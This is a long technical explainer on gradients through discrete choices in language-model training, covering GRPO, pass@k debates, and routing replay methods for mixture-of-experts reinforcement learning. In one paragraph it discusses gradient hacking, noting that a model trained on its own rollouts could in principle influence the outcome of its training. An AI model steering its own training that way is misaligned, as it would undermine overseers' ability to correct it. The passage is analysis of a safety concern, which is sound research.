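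DeepSeek's sparse attention, introduced in 2025, applies the idea to choosing which earlier tokens to read. Attention normally compares each token with all earlier ones. In the sparse version, a small network called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention reads only the highest-scoring ones. The indexer learns to match the main attention's weights and receives no gradient from the language-modelling loss. Training begins with a short phase in which the main attention reads all earlier tokens, so the indexer gets targets even for tokens it will later skip. After that, it gets targets only for the tokens it selects.

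The indexer has an advantage over an expert router because attention weights already show how much the model uses each token, while no similar quantity shows which expert would have given the lowest loss.

### Testing other routes

A counterfactual test measures that loss directly by running a token again with a different expert and comparing the results. In the three-expert example, it would show whether switching to expert 2 lowers the loss by about 0.4, since a first-order estimate can be wrong for such a large change. Testing every possible swap is impractical because each one requires running the later layers again. For a single token, replacing one of OLMoE's 8 selected experts with one of the other 56 gives 448 possible swaps per layer, or 7,168 across its 16 layers.

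In 2026, Brogueira and colleagues made a coarser change to the routes by taking models trained with two experts per token and running them with eight. The softmax model's loss rose by 0.58, which makes its perplexity about 1.8 times as high. Adding the experts ranked third to eighth was therefore harmful on average. The loss of a model with sparsemax, which can assign weights of exactly zero, rose by only 0.02 because most of the added experts had a weight of zero.

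He and colleagues instead removed the least used 25% of experts. Performance fell by more than 10%, so rarely selected experts matter for the tokens that reach them. Both results suggest that trained routers pick experts with some skill. But the results are averages over many tokens, and for a minority of those tokens, a particular expert that was not run could have been better.

Even trying every swap would underestimate the experts that did not run. Expert 2 has not been trained on tokens that always go to expert 1, so its current loss on them doesn't show how well it would do after training.

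### Gains at equal compute

SparseMixer has the best evidence of a gain at equal compute. Its updates took the same time as the Switch Transformer's in all eight settings, from 0.32 seconds for the smallest translation model to 1.98 seconds for the largest pretraining run. But the models were small, and the translation gain shrank from about 0.55 BLEU with two or four experts to less than 0.3 with eight or sixteen. Modern models have dozens or hundreds of experts and select several at a time.

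DenseMixer's accuracy gains come from much more computation per update. If a forward pass through OLMoE's expert layers takes one unit of compute and a backward pass takes two, a conventional update of those layers takes three. Running eight times as many experts forward raises this to at least ten. In pretraining, the conventional method could use the same compute to train those layers on more than three times as many tokens, which would probably help more than a better router gradient. Fine-tuning is different because extra compute can't add problems to a training set such as GSM8K, which has only 7,473.

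ProbMoE's optimised version ran almost as fast as conventional fine-tuning and used about the same memory. However, some ProbMoE runs needed more training steps, up to eight passes through the data, and conventional fine-tuning didn't get the same extension in the comparison. Zhao and colleagues leave pretraining to future work, so it is still unknown whether sampled sets of experts would help a router that starts with no useful routes to preserve.

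## Training a model on its own sampled outputs

A language model generating text makes a discrete choice at every token, as a router does when it picks which experts run, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. Pretraining avoids these choices by taking its context from existing text. Training on rollouts, which are answers sampled from the model itself, corrects the model only on text it wrote, so its choices determine which text it trains on.

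### Mistakes on unfamiliar text

Suppose a model trained only on human text makes a mistake at 1% of tokens. After 100 tokens, the chance of at least one mistake is 63%, and the model predicts every token after a mistake from a context unlike its training text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. It does little harm if the model usually recovers from a mistake, but a lot if one mistake makes the next more likely.

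Scheduled sampling, proposed in 2015, replaces some context tokens with tokens sampled from the model, more often as training goes on. The targets still come from the original text, so they may not fit the new context. If the text is "I had a long day" and the model samples "day" in place of "long", the target for the next position is still "day", so training favours "I had a day day".

Scheduled sampling also omits part of the gradient. A sampled token affects the loss at every later position, but the backward pass misses the effect of changing that token's probability, as with the toy gate. A score-function term would supply the missing part.

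DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), a 2011 imitation learning method, uses an expert to correct the training targets. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, and the learner trains again with these examples added to the training set. For example, a driving program trained only on good driving has no examples of a car drifting out of its lane. With DAgger, the program drifts while driving, and the expert's labels then show how to steer back. The expert has to be available to label whatever situations the learner reaches, which can be expensive with human experts.

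On-policy distillation uses a stronger language model as the expert. The student model writes an answer, the teacher model computes probabilities for the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A 1,000-token answer gives 1,000 comparisons, instead of the single number it would get from being marked right or wrong. Common versions treat the student's text as fixed, so, like scheduled sampling, they leave out the part of the gradient that comes from the parameters' effect on which tokens are sampled. Unlike in scheduled sampling, the targets fit the context, because the teacher computes them from the student's text.

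### The policy gradient for a language model

Often there is no teacher, only a program that checks the final answer. The score-function estimator needs nothing more. Its terms add up over the tokens of an answer as they do over the moves of a game, so the gradient of the expected reward is the average over sampled answers of

reward × Σ (gradient of the log-probability of token t, given the question and the earlier tokens).

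Once the model has sampled an answer, the tokens are fixed data, so no derivative passes through the choice of a token or through the checker that scores the answer. The program feeds the finished answer back into the network, and the backward pass starts from the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the checker gives a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, the update is an ordinary pretraining step on the model's own correct answers.

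Suppose the model gave three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and sampled the second. The derivatives of that token's log-probability with respect to the three tokens' scores (logits) are −0.5, 0.7 and −0.2. A positive reward therefore raises the second score and lowers the other two, and a negative reward does the opposite. Every token in the answer is weighted by the same reward, so when a failed proof gets a negative reward, its correct steps also become less likely.

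The backward pass still reaches every parameter that contributed to the log-probabilities. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues from this that no part of a network can avoid being corrected, because gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to its local effect on the loss, summed over all paths. The argument depends on a differentiable connection between that part and the loss, and on training data that the model's outputs don't affect. The second condition fails when a model trains on its own rollouts, so its exploration could in principle influence the outcome of its training.

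### Group baselines

A baseline matters here for the reasons given in the section on policy gradients. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a 2017 method, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in 2024, does without that network. It samples a group of G answers to the same question and gives each answer an advantage:

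advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The advantage then replaces the reward in the policy gradient. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

The group mean includes the answer's own reward, so it breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled choice. Without division by the standard deviation, the effect is small. The average gradient keeps its direction and is multiplied by 1 − 1/G, which shrinks it by about 6% for a group of 16. The leave-one-out baseline avoids this shrinkage. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much weight each question gets.

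### Importance ratios and clipping

Writing long answers takes time, so a program usually generates a large batch and splits it into several updates. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers, so training has become off-policy. The standard correction multiplies each term by an importance ratio, the current probability divided by the probability when sampled. If a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.25, its ratio is 1.25, meaning the current model would pick it 1.25 times as often.

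The exact correction needs the ratio for the whole answer, which is the product of the token ratios and can become extreme. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, the product would be about 21,000. Token ratios normally fall on both sides of 1, so the product is less extreme on average but still very noisy.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains why most programs can weight each token by its own ratio instead of the product of all the ratios. If the ratios are 1 + δ with small δ, their product is roughly 1 plus the sum of the δs, and the token-by-token gradient is the gradient of that sum. For ten tokens with a ratio of 1.01, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.10. For 1,000 such tokens, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. Per-token weighting therefore works only while the two policies stay close.

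PPO's clipping helps to keep them close. For each token, the program maximises

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage),

where the clipped ratio can't leave a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Take a token with a sampling probability of 0.20 in an answer with a positive advantage. Once its probability passes 0.24, the clipped term is the smaller one. That term is constant, so the token's gradient is zero. In an answer with a negative advantage, the gradient stops below 0.16. The minimum keeps the gradient alive when the probability has moved the wrong way, for example when a token from a good answer has dropped to 0.14.

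Clipping is itself a branch, and its gradient is deliberately zero on one side. This biases the update but improves stability. A token's probability can still move past the clipping limit, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters.

Zheng and colleagues tested these corrections on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using hundreds of thousands of hours of processor time. With one update per batch, the plain policy gradient with importance ratios was the most stable method. It still needed the ratios because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. With several updates per batch, training also needed clipping and a way to hold the expert routes fixed, which the next section explains.

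### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same question. If all the answers are wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the question adds nothing to the reward gradient. The same happens if all the answers are right.

If a model succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that 16 independent samples all fail is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G samples contains at least one success and one failure as 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the success rate. For small p, this is roughly Gp.

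| Success rate | All 16 fail | All 16 succeed | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 85.1% | 0% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 0% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| 99% | 0% | 85.1% | 14.9% |

The zeros and the 100% are rounded. Increasing the group size helps, but slowly. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the program has to sample 299 answers to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

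When a group at that rate contains a success, it usually contains exactly one. The mean reward is then 1/16 = 0.0625 and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375) = 0.242. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.9375/0.242 = 3.87, and each wrong answer gets −0.0625/0.242 = −0.26. The advantages sum to zero, so the correct answer's advantage is equal in size to those of the 15 wrong answers combined.

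That weight makes the update large but not reliable. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that the part of the update that comes from successes then depends on a single sample, with no others to average it with. The update reinforces whatever that answer contained, including odd phrasing, detours and perhaps a lucky guess.

Learning is also weak at both ends for a reason that has nothing to do with group size. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward on a question is its success rate p. Let S⁺ be the average score of the correct answers, meaning the average gradient of their log-probabilities, and let S⁻ be the average score of the wrong ones. Wrong answers earn nothing, so

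gradient of p = p × S⁺.

The score averages to zero over all answers, so pS⁺ + (1 − p)S⁻ = 0. It follows that (1 − p)(S⁺ − S⁻) = S⁺, and substituting this gives

gradient of p = p(1 − p) × (S⁺ − S⁻).

The toy gate's gradient had the same factor, p(1 − p). It is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 1% or 99%, about 25 times smaller, because there are hardly any successes to reinforce at 1% and hardly any failures to remove at 99%. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) derives a matching limit for groups of finite size G, in which the average squared size of the update is at most proportional to p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G). The gradient also depends on the difference between S⁺ and S⁻, which varies from question to question.

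GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a large group the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so, as *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) notes, a factor of √(p(1 − p)) remains, which is only five times smaller at p = 1% than at 50%. Division helps less in groups of 16, because it has no effect when every sample in the group fails. Averaged over all possible groups of that size, the factor is about 13 times smaller at 1% than at 50%.

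The division also favours questions that the model has nearly mastered. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) expresses GRPO's weight on each question's gradient as 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at both 1% and 99%. The extra weight seems useful at 1%, but at 99% the model has almost no room to improve on the question.

Groups without a signal are common in practice. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) reports that they become more frequent during training, because the model's answers to easy questions become all correct while its answers to hard ones stay all wrong. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of questions with no correct answer and the model's relative performance across checkpoints. This is weak evidence that the missing gradient does harm, since a worse model would fail more questions anyway.

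Several remedies change which questions the model trains on or where its answers start. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects questions with intermediate success rates. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the model's answer with the opening of a known solution, so that more attempts succeed. It was designed for problems of which ordinary GRPO solves only about 35% within 16 attempts.

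Choosing better questions may help less than one would expect from the arithmetic. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) cites a controlled comparison in which no method of selecting rollouts reliably beat uniform sampling. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) disputes the assumption that a model can learn any example that earns a reward.

### New abilities or likelier ones

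A policy gradient can reinforce only outputs that the model samples. Researchers therefore disagree about whether such training teaches a model anything new or only makes its existing good answers more likely.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 indicates how many problems the model can solve at all. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce, pass@1 would rise and pass@256 would not change.

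Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found roughly that. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
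| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy (pass@1) nearly tripled, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by about five points. On the training problems, pass@1 also rose, from 9.9% to 42.5%, and pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. Pass@256 can fall without the model losing a skill entirely. If a problem's success rate drops from 1% to 0.25%, its chance of being solved within 256 attempts falls from 92% to 47%, but pass@1 barely changes.

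They also compared which problems the models solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solved 23. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

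One objection to pass@256 is that a weak model can guess a numerical answer if it has enough attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Programming problems showed the same pattern, and they are nearly impossible to solve by guessing, so guessing doesn't explain the result.

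But their claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones at large k seems too strong. In a comparison of six training algorithms on the same model, pass@256 on the 821 test problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1%. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six exceeded the base model, though by at most 1.2 points. Coverage hardly changed in these runs, and it clearly declined only with longer training.

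*What Broke & Why* (2026), a small replication, found the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, while the base model solved more problems when given many attempts. The paper calls the result decisive, but the test had only 30 problems, so each one accounts for 3.3 points of pass@k.

The main reply from 2025 was that the training runs had been too short. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can let a model solve some problems that the base model didn't solve even with extensive sampling, according to the summary by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. The falling pass@256 in the table above is evidence against this, so training length can't be the only factor. The choice of problems and the details of the method probably matter too. Yue and colleagues left open whether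 much larger training runs would overtake the base model.

Another reply is that training can produce new abilities by improving old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, which lets it complete long solutions that the base model never produced. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. The chance of a full solution is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, and 256 attempts would find one less than 1% of the time. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 95%, the model solves the long problem on 36% of first attempts, which counts as a new ability under pass@256 even though the model could already do each step.

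The disagreement is therefore partly about what "new" means. A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so no answer is new in the strictest sense. But researchers can measure whether the trained model finds solutions that the base model doesn't find within a stated number of attempts.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested when this happens. The task combined two operations on strings of five digits, one that rotates the string and one that adds 3 to its first digit. Qu taught three small models both operations separately, until they performed each almost perfectly. Some versions also saw 100 or 300 worked examples of the operations in combination. All then had the same GRPO training on combinations of two to four operations, with a reward only for a fully correct solution. The table gives pass@1 before and after that training:

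| Model | No worked combinations | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Two models that knew both operations learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. Every group of samples was therefore an all-failed group, with no reward to learn from. A hundred examples were enough to produce some successes, and reinforcement learning then made them more frequent. It also widened the range of problems the models could solve, which goes beyond sharpening. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with 300 examples, pass@64 rose from 53.3% to 97.1%.

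A measured pass rate of zero on a test set doesn't prove that reinforcement learning will fail. Gemma improved from a measured rate of zero. Qu checked the training problems and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each, and these rare successes were apparently enough to get learning started.

Abdulsalam and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a new procedure can form. They trained a small model from scratch on an invented language in which each symbol stands for one or more short strings. The model learned to replace strings with symbols one step at a time, and then had to reduce a long word to a single symbol within 256 tokens. The step-by-step solutions to the harder problems exceeded that limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 problems within 1,024 attempts, and none in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement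 learning with GRPO, it solved problems in those groups within 16 attempts.

Because the rules of the language are known, the researchers could classify every step. Early in training, GRPO strengthened the single replacements, and later the model began to merge them. If "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", the model could go straight from "bae" to "a". These merged steps became more common than single ones after about 12,500 iterations, and the model reused them on other problems.

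They also trained a copy of the model by imitation, keeping only its correct answers and training on them as ordinary text. This copy improved faster at first but then levelled off, and its answers contained many invalid steps. The difference seems to come from the failed attempts, which imitation discards. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step occurs in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures. Imitation trains the model to repeat the step because it appears in correct answers. GRPO gives each success a weight of 1.73 and each failure a weight of −0.58, so the step's total weight is 2 × 1.73 − 9 × 0.58, or about −1.7, and the step becomes less likely.

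The result also held for Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on a task of simplifying logic circuits. After a first training stage, in which it learned to remove one gate at a time, the model rarely solved problems that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four levels of difficulty within 16 attempts. It also correctly applied a kind of shortcut it had never been shown or needed in training, on 7 of 9 circuits.

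This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can assemble a procedure that the starting model almost never produces. But the problems were hard mainly because of the token limit. The starting model could already do the individual steps, so it only had to learn to abbreviate them to fit. The result may not extend to mathematics problems that need an unfamiliar idea.

Outside such controlled tasks, the evidence on plain reinforcement learning fits Yue and colleagues' view better. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on three mathematics benchmarks. Plain reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then tried a three-round curriculum. In each round, they measured which problems the current model could solve within 256 attempts,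 trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, and continued with GRPO. After the curriculum, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models.

So a little outside help can make unreachable problems reachable, which gives reinforcement learning successes to learn from. Because the teacher supplied the first solutions, the curriculum's gain doesn't show that reinforcement learning found the new ones by itself. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that rewards help to create abilities only when something else, such as search, interaction with an environment or new information, changes which answers the model can reach.

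A model trained on its own text may not gain new abilities, even when a teacher corrects that text. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* cites studies concluding that on-policy distillation, which trains a model this way, mostly sharpens existing abilities, much like reinforcement learning. The teacher's corrections are detailed, but they apply only to contexts that the student reaches on its own. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

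## When training takes a different route from sampling

A mixture-of-experts language model makes two kinds of discrete choice, selecting experts and sampling tokens. Reinforcement learning on such a model usually uses two programs. A rollout engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates answers quickly, and a training engine, such as Megatron, runs them through the model again to compute the gradient. The training engine keeps the sampled tokens fixed but normally reruns the routers, which often select different experts, so the gradient reaches experts that did not produce the text.

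### How the routes come apart

The training and sampling engines can disagree even with identical parameters, because computers round after each addition and the engines add numbers in different orders. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Such errors usually stay small, but when two experts are nearly tied for the last slot, they can change which one the router selects, and the output jumps. If the experts' scores are 1.001 and 1.000 in one engine, an error of 0.002 in the other can reverse their order.

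Stale parameters can also make the routes differ. When a program makes several updates from one batch of answers, or generates new answers while training continues, the routers may have changed since the model wrote the text. Jin, Wang and colleagues (*Router Drift Control*, 2026) call any difference between the rollout route and the training route router drift. They note that making the sampling and training engines round identically would remove the numerical cause but not the staleness.

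In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the numerical cause alone. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that selects 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers. SGLang generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems, and Megatron then processed the same text with the same parameters. About 10% of the routers picked different experts, and because each token passes through 48 layers, 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one of them.

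Most of these flips barely change the token's probability. The engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of 2 for only about one token in 4,000. That is still two or three tokens in a 10,000-token answer, and roughly ten times the rate in a comparable model without experts.

The gap can grow during training. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, the share of tokens with such a large difference passed 10% after 60 steps, at about the time training collapsed. *What Broke & Why* describes a run without any correction that failed at step 10. When Ma and colleagues froze the router's parameters, training still collapsed at about step 120, probably because the router's inputs keep changing as the rest of the model learns.

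### Same probabilities, different experts

Programs usually use the tokens' importance ratios to check for a mismatch between sampling and training. Jin and colleagues show that a change of route can leave no sign in these ratios.

Suppose a layer runs two experts per token. Both engines select expert A with a weight of 0.6. The rollout engine adds expert B and the training engine adds expert C, each with a weight of 0.4. The token's input is x = 2, expert B computes 0.5x, and expert C computes x − 1, so both output 1 and the layer's output is the same on either route. If the rest of the computation is also the same, the token probabilities are identical and the importance ratio is exactly 1.

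But the two routes send the gradient to different experts. If the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output is −1, the selected expert's weight on x gets a gradient of −1 × 0.4 × 2 = −0.8. This gradient goes to expert B on the rollout route and to expert C on the training route. The two experts give the same output only at x = 2. At x = 3 they output 1.5 and 2, so the choice of which expert to train matters for later inputs.

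The example shows that token probabilities can hide router drift, but since two experts will rarely agree exactly, it doesn't show how much harm the hidden part of the drift does. In the measurements from Qwen3-30B-A3B, almost every token changed its route somewhere and very few changed their probability much, which suggests that partly hidden drift is common.

It is also unclear which expert should get the gradient. Ma and colleagues regard training an expert that took no part in generating the text as a source of noise. But the score-function estimator requires the gradient of the current model's log-probability, and the current model uses expert C. With exact importance ratios, expert C would be the right one to train, even though expert B helped generate the text. Training expert B can be justified only if the ratios are inexact.

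### Why fixing the route helps

Zheng and colleagues make that case with the first-order approximation from the previous section, which holds only while the token ratios are close to 1. They split each ratio into two factors:

ratio = (old parameters in the training engine ÷ old parameters in the rollout engine) × (new parameters ÷ old parameters, both in the training engine).

Each term is the probability of the sampled token. Suppose the rollout engine gave a token a probability of 0.20, the training engine computes 0.16 from the same parameters, and after some updates it computes 0.24. The factor for the difference between engines is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8, the factor for the updates is 0.24/0.16 = 1.5, and the full ratio is their product, 1.2. GRPO in its original form uses only the factor for the updates, so it would weight this token by 1.5.

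A changed route can move either factor far from 1. If it doubles one token's ratio and all the others stay at 1, the product of the ratios is 2, so the exact correction doubles the weight of every token in the answer, while per-token weighting doubles the weight of only that token. The approximation gets worse as more tokens change route.

Routing replay avoids this by recording which experts ran and forcing the training engine to use them again, so that the probabilities in a ratio come from the same experts. It has two versions:

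- R2, or vanilla routing replay, records the experts that the training engine picks with the old parameters and reuses them for every update on that batch. This steadies the factor for the updates.
- R3, or rollout routing replay, records the experts in the rollout engine and uses them throughout training. This steadies both factors.

R3, which Ma and colleagues introduced, reuses only the rollout engine's choice of experts. Suppose the rollout engine ran experts 1 and 2, and the training engine now computes scores of 2.0, 1.000 and 1.001 for three experts. The training engine would normally run experts 1 and 3, but R3 makes it run experts 1 and 2, and a softmax over their current scores gives gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The router still learns through these weights, but expert 3 and its score get no gradient from this token.

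Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that replay therefore trains a slightly different model from the one in use, which picks its own routes instead of following fixed ones. R3 alters every update, but R2 leaves the first update on a batch unchanged because the recorded experts are the ones the training engine would have picked anyway.

Since theory alone couldn't settle whether the benefit outweighs this bias, they ran experiments on a model fine-tuned from the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated answers with 8-bit numbers and trained with 16-bit ones, which made the engines disagree more than usual. All the comparisons in this table also used importance ratios:

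| Updates per batch | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | R3 brought the engines' probabilities closer but gave no gain |
| 2 | R2 did better than R3 |
| 4 or 8 | R3 did better, and R2 did not keep training stable |

They suggest that the benefit of R3 outweighs the bias it introduces only when the parameters have moved far enough. This fits the order of the results, though they did not measure the bias.

### Results and costs of R3

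With R3, the share of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of 2 fell from one in 4,000 to about one in 170,000. Ma and colleagues then trained two versions of the model with one update per batch. They compared R3 with truncated importance sampling (TIS), which weights each token by the ratio between the engines but caps the weight, here at 2. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

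| Method | Fine-tuned model | Collapsed at step | Base model | Collapsed at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.23 | 60 | 61.69 | 105 |
| GRPO with TIS | 66.24 | 105 | 69.22 | – |
| GRPO with R3 | 71.83 | – | 70.73 | – |
| GRPO with both | 70.14 | – | 69.17 | – |

No run with R3 collapsed within the 180 steps. On a software engineering task, GRPO alone collapsed after about 90 steps and reached 31.8%, while GRPO with R3 stayed stable and reached 38.6%. R3 also prevented a collapse in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model from a different family.

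These results conflict with Zheng and colleagues' finding that R3 gives no gain at one update per batch. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the conflict may come from Ma and colleagues' short runs and use of 16-bit numbers for generation. In their own 8-bit setting, R3 without importance ratios failed quickly. Replay makes the engines use the same experts, but their arithmetic inside those experts still differs, and lower precision increases the difference.

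R3 needs little extra computation if the software supports it well. Ma and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3.45% with the training framework veRL. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer framework that supports R3 with an overhead of 1.9%, and reports a 32% slowdown for veRL in the same configuration. The large gap between the two veRL figures suggests that the slowdown depends heavily on the set-up.

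Replay becomes harder when an answer spans two versions of the model. To avoid waiting for a few very long answers, some programs pause them, update the parameters, and finish the answers with the new model. Before continuing, the rollout engine normally reprocesses the first part with the new parameters, which gives that part new routes. Training then needs both sets of routes for the first part, the old ones to score its tokens and the new ones when those tokens serve as context for the second part.

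Ma and colleagues describe three ways to keep the routes consistent. The program can train on the two parts separately, which repeats some computation. It can make the rollout engine reuse the old routes when it reprocesses the first part, which complicates the software. Or it can skip the reprocessing and continue from the old model's stored state, which may make the rest of the answer worse.

### Correcting whole answers instead

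*Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced GSPO, takes a different approach. According to *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), replay takes extra memory and communication and can limit what the model is able to learn. GSPO leaves the routes alone and replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer. *HISPO* (2026) gives the formula:

answer ratio = (product of the token ratios)^(1/number of tokens).

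GSPO's answer ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO clips it once per answer and gives every token the same weight. If a routing flip gives one token in a 1,000-token answer a ratio of 5, and all the other ratios are 1, the answer ratio is only 1.0016.

*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues that this averaging keeps the ratio stable even if 10% of tokens switch experts. That depends on the changes in token probability cancelling out. If 100 of 1,000 tokens switch, and half of them double in probability while the other half halve, the answer ratio is exactly 1, but if all 100 halve, it is 0.93.

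A ratio of 0.93 is very far from 1 on GSPO's scale. Ma and colleagues used a clipping range of 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO, so even the ratio of 1.0016 from a single flip would stop the gradient for a whole answer with a positive advantage. With GRPO's usual range of about 0.8 to 1.2, GSPO would almost never clip. *What Broke & Why* warns that setting the range on the wrong scale can ruin a run without any visible error.

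The geometric mean is also not the exact correction. In the previous section's example, the exact weight was about 21,000, while GSPO's would be 1.01. The weight may hardly matter, though. When *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed it but kept the clipping for whole answers, the learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped on Qwen3-30B-A3B. GSPO's benefit therefore seems to come mainly from leaving out answers whose probability has changed too much.

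Ma and colleagues' results only partly support the claim in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that GSPO fundamentally resolves the problem of changing experts and makes replay unnecessary. With eight updates per batch, GSPO averaged 66.76 without collapsing, while GRPO averaged 48.84 and collapsed at step 120. GRPO with R3 averaged 68.05, slightly higher than GSPO alone, and GSPO with R3 averaged 69.00. On a version of the model fine-tuned for long reasoning, with four updates per batch, GSPO collapsed at step 90, while GRPO with R3 stayed stable.

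Zheng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on GSPO, later found replay essential once a batch is used for more than one update. They clipped individual tokens and left clipping of whole answers to future work, so their results don't show that GSPO would have failed in the same tests.

### Predicting the next route

A recorded route goes out of date as the router learns. In *PR²*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to record a route that the updated router would also choose. Their method, predictive routing replay, adds a small predictor to each router. When the program records a route, the predictor adds a correction to each expert's score, and the program stores the experts with the highest corrected scores. Training then replays these experts, as in R2.

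Suppose two experts are candidates for the last routing slot, with scores of 1.05 and 1.00, and recent updates have been raising the second expert's score on similar tokens. R2 records the first expert for the whole batch. If the predictor adds 0.10 to the second expert's score, bringing it to 1.10, PR² records the second expert, which gets a gradient from the first update onwards.

The predictor learns by comparing its corrected probabilities with those of the current router later in the same batch. Dong and colleagues prove that both distributions select the same experts if the KL divergence between them is within a limit. That limit is half the square of the gap in probability between the last selected expert and the next-ranked one. For a gap of 0.02, it is 0.0002. The guarantee is therefore weakest for near-ties, where most flips happen.

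They trained the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and averaged accuracy over four mathematics competitions. PR³ applies the same prediction to R3, so the rollout engine also uses the predicted experts when it generates the text.

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | R2 | PR² | R3 | PR³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.74 | 35.76 | 37.55 | 46.80 | 42.14 | 44.70 |
| 4 | 30.60 | 36.51 | 33.24 | 46.24 | 42.73 | 46.03 |
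| 8 | 30.31 | 33.16 | 33.74 | 41.90 | 37.75 | 40.00 |

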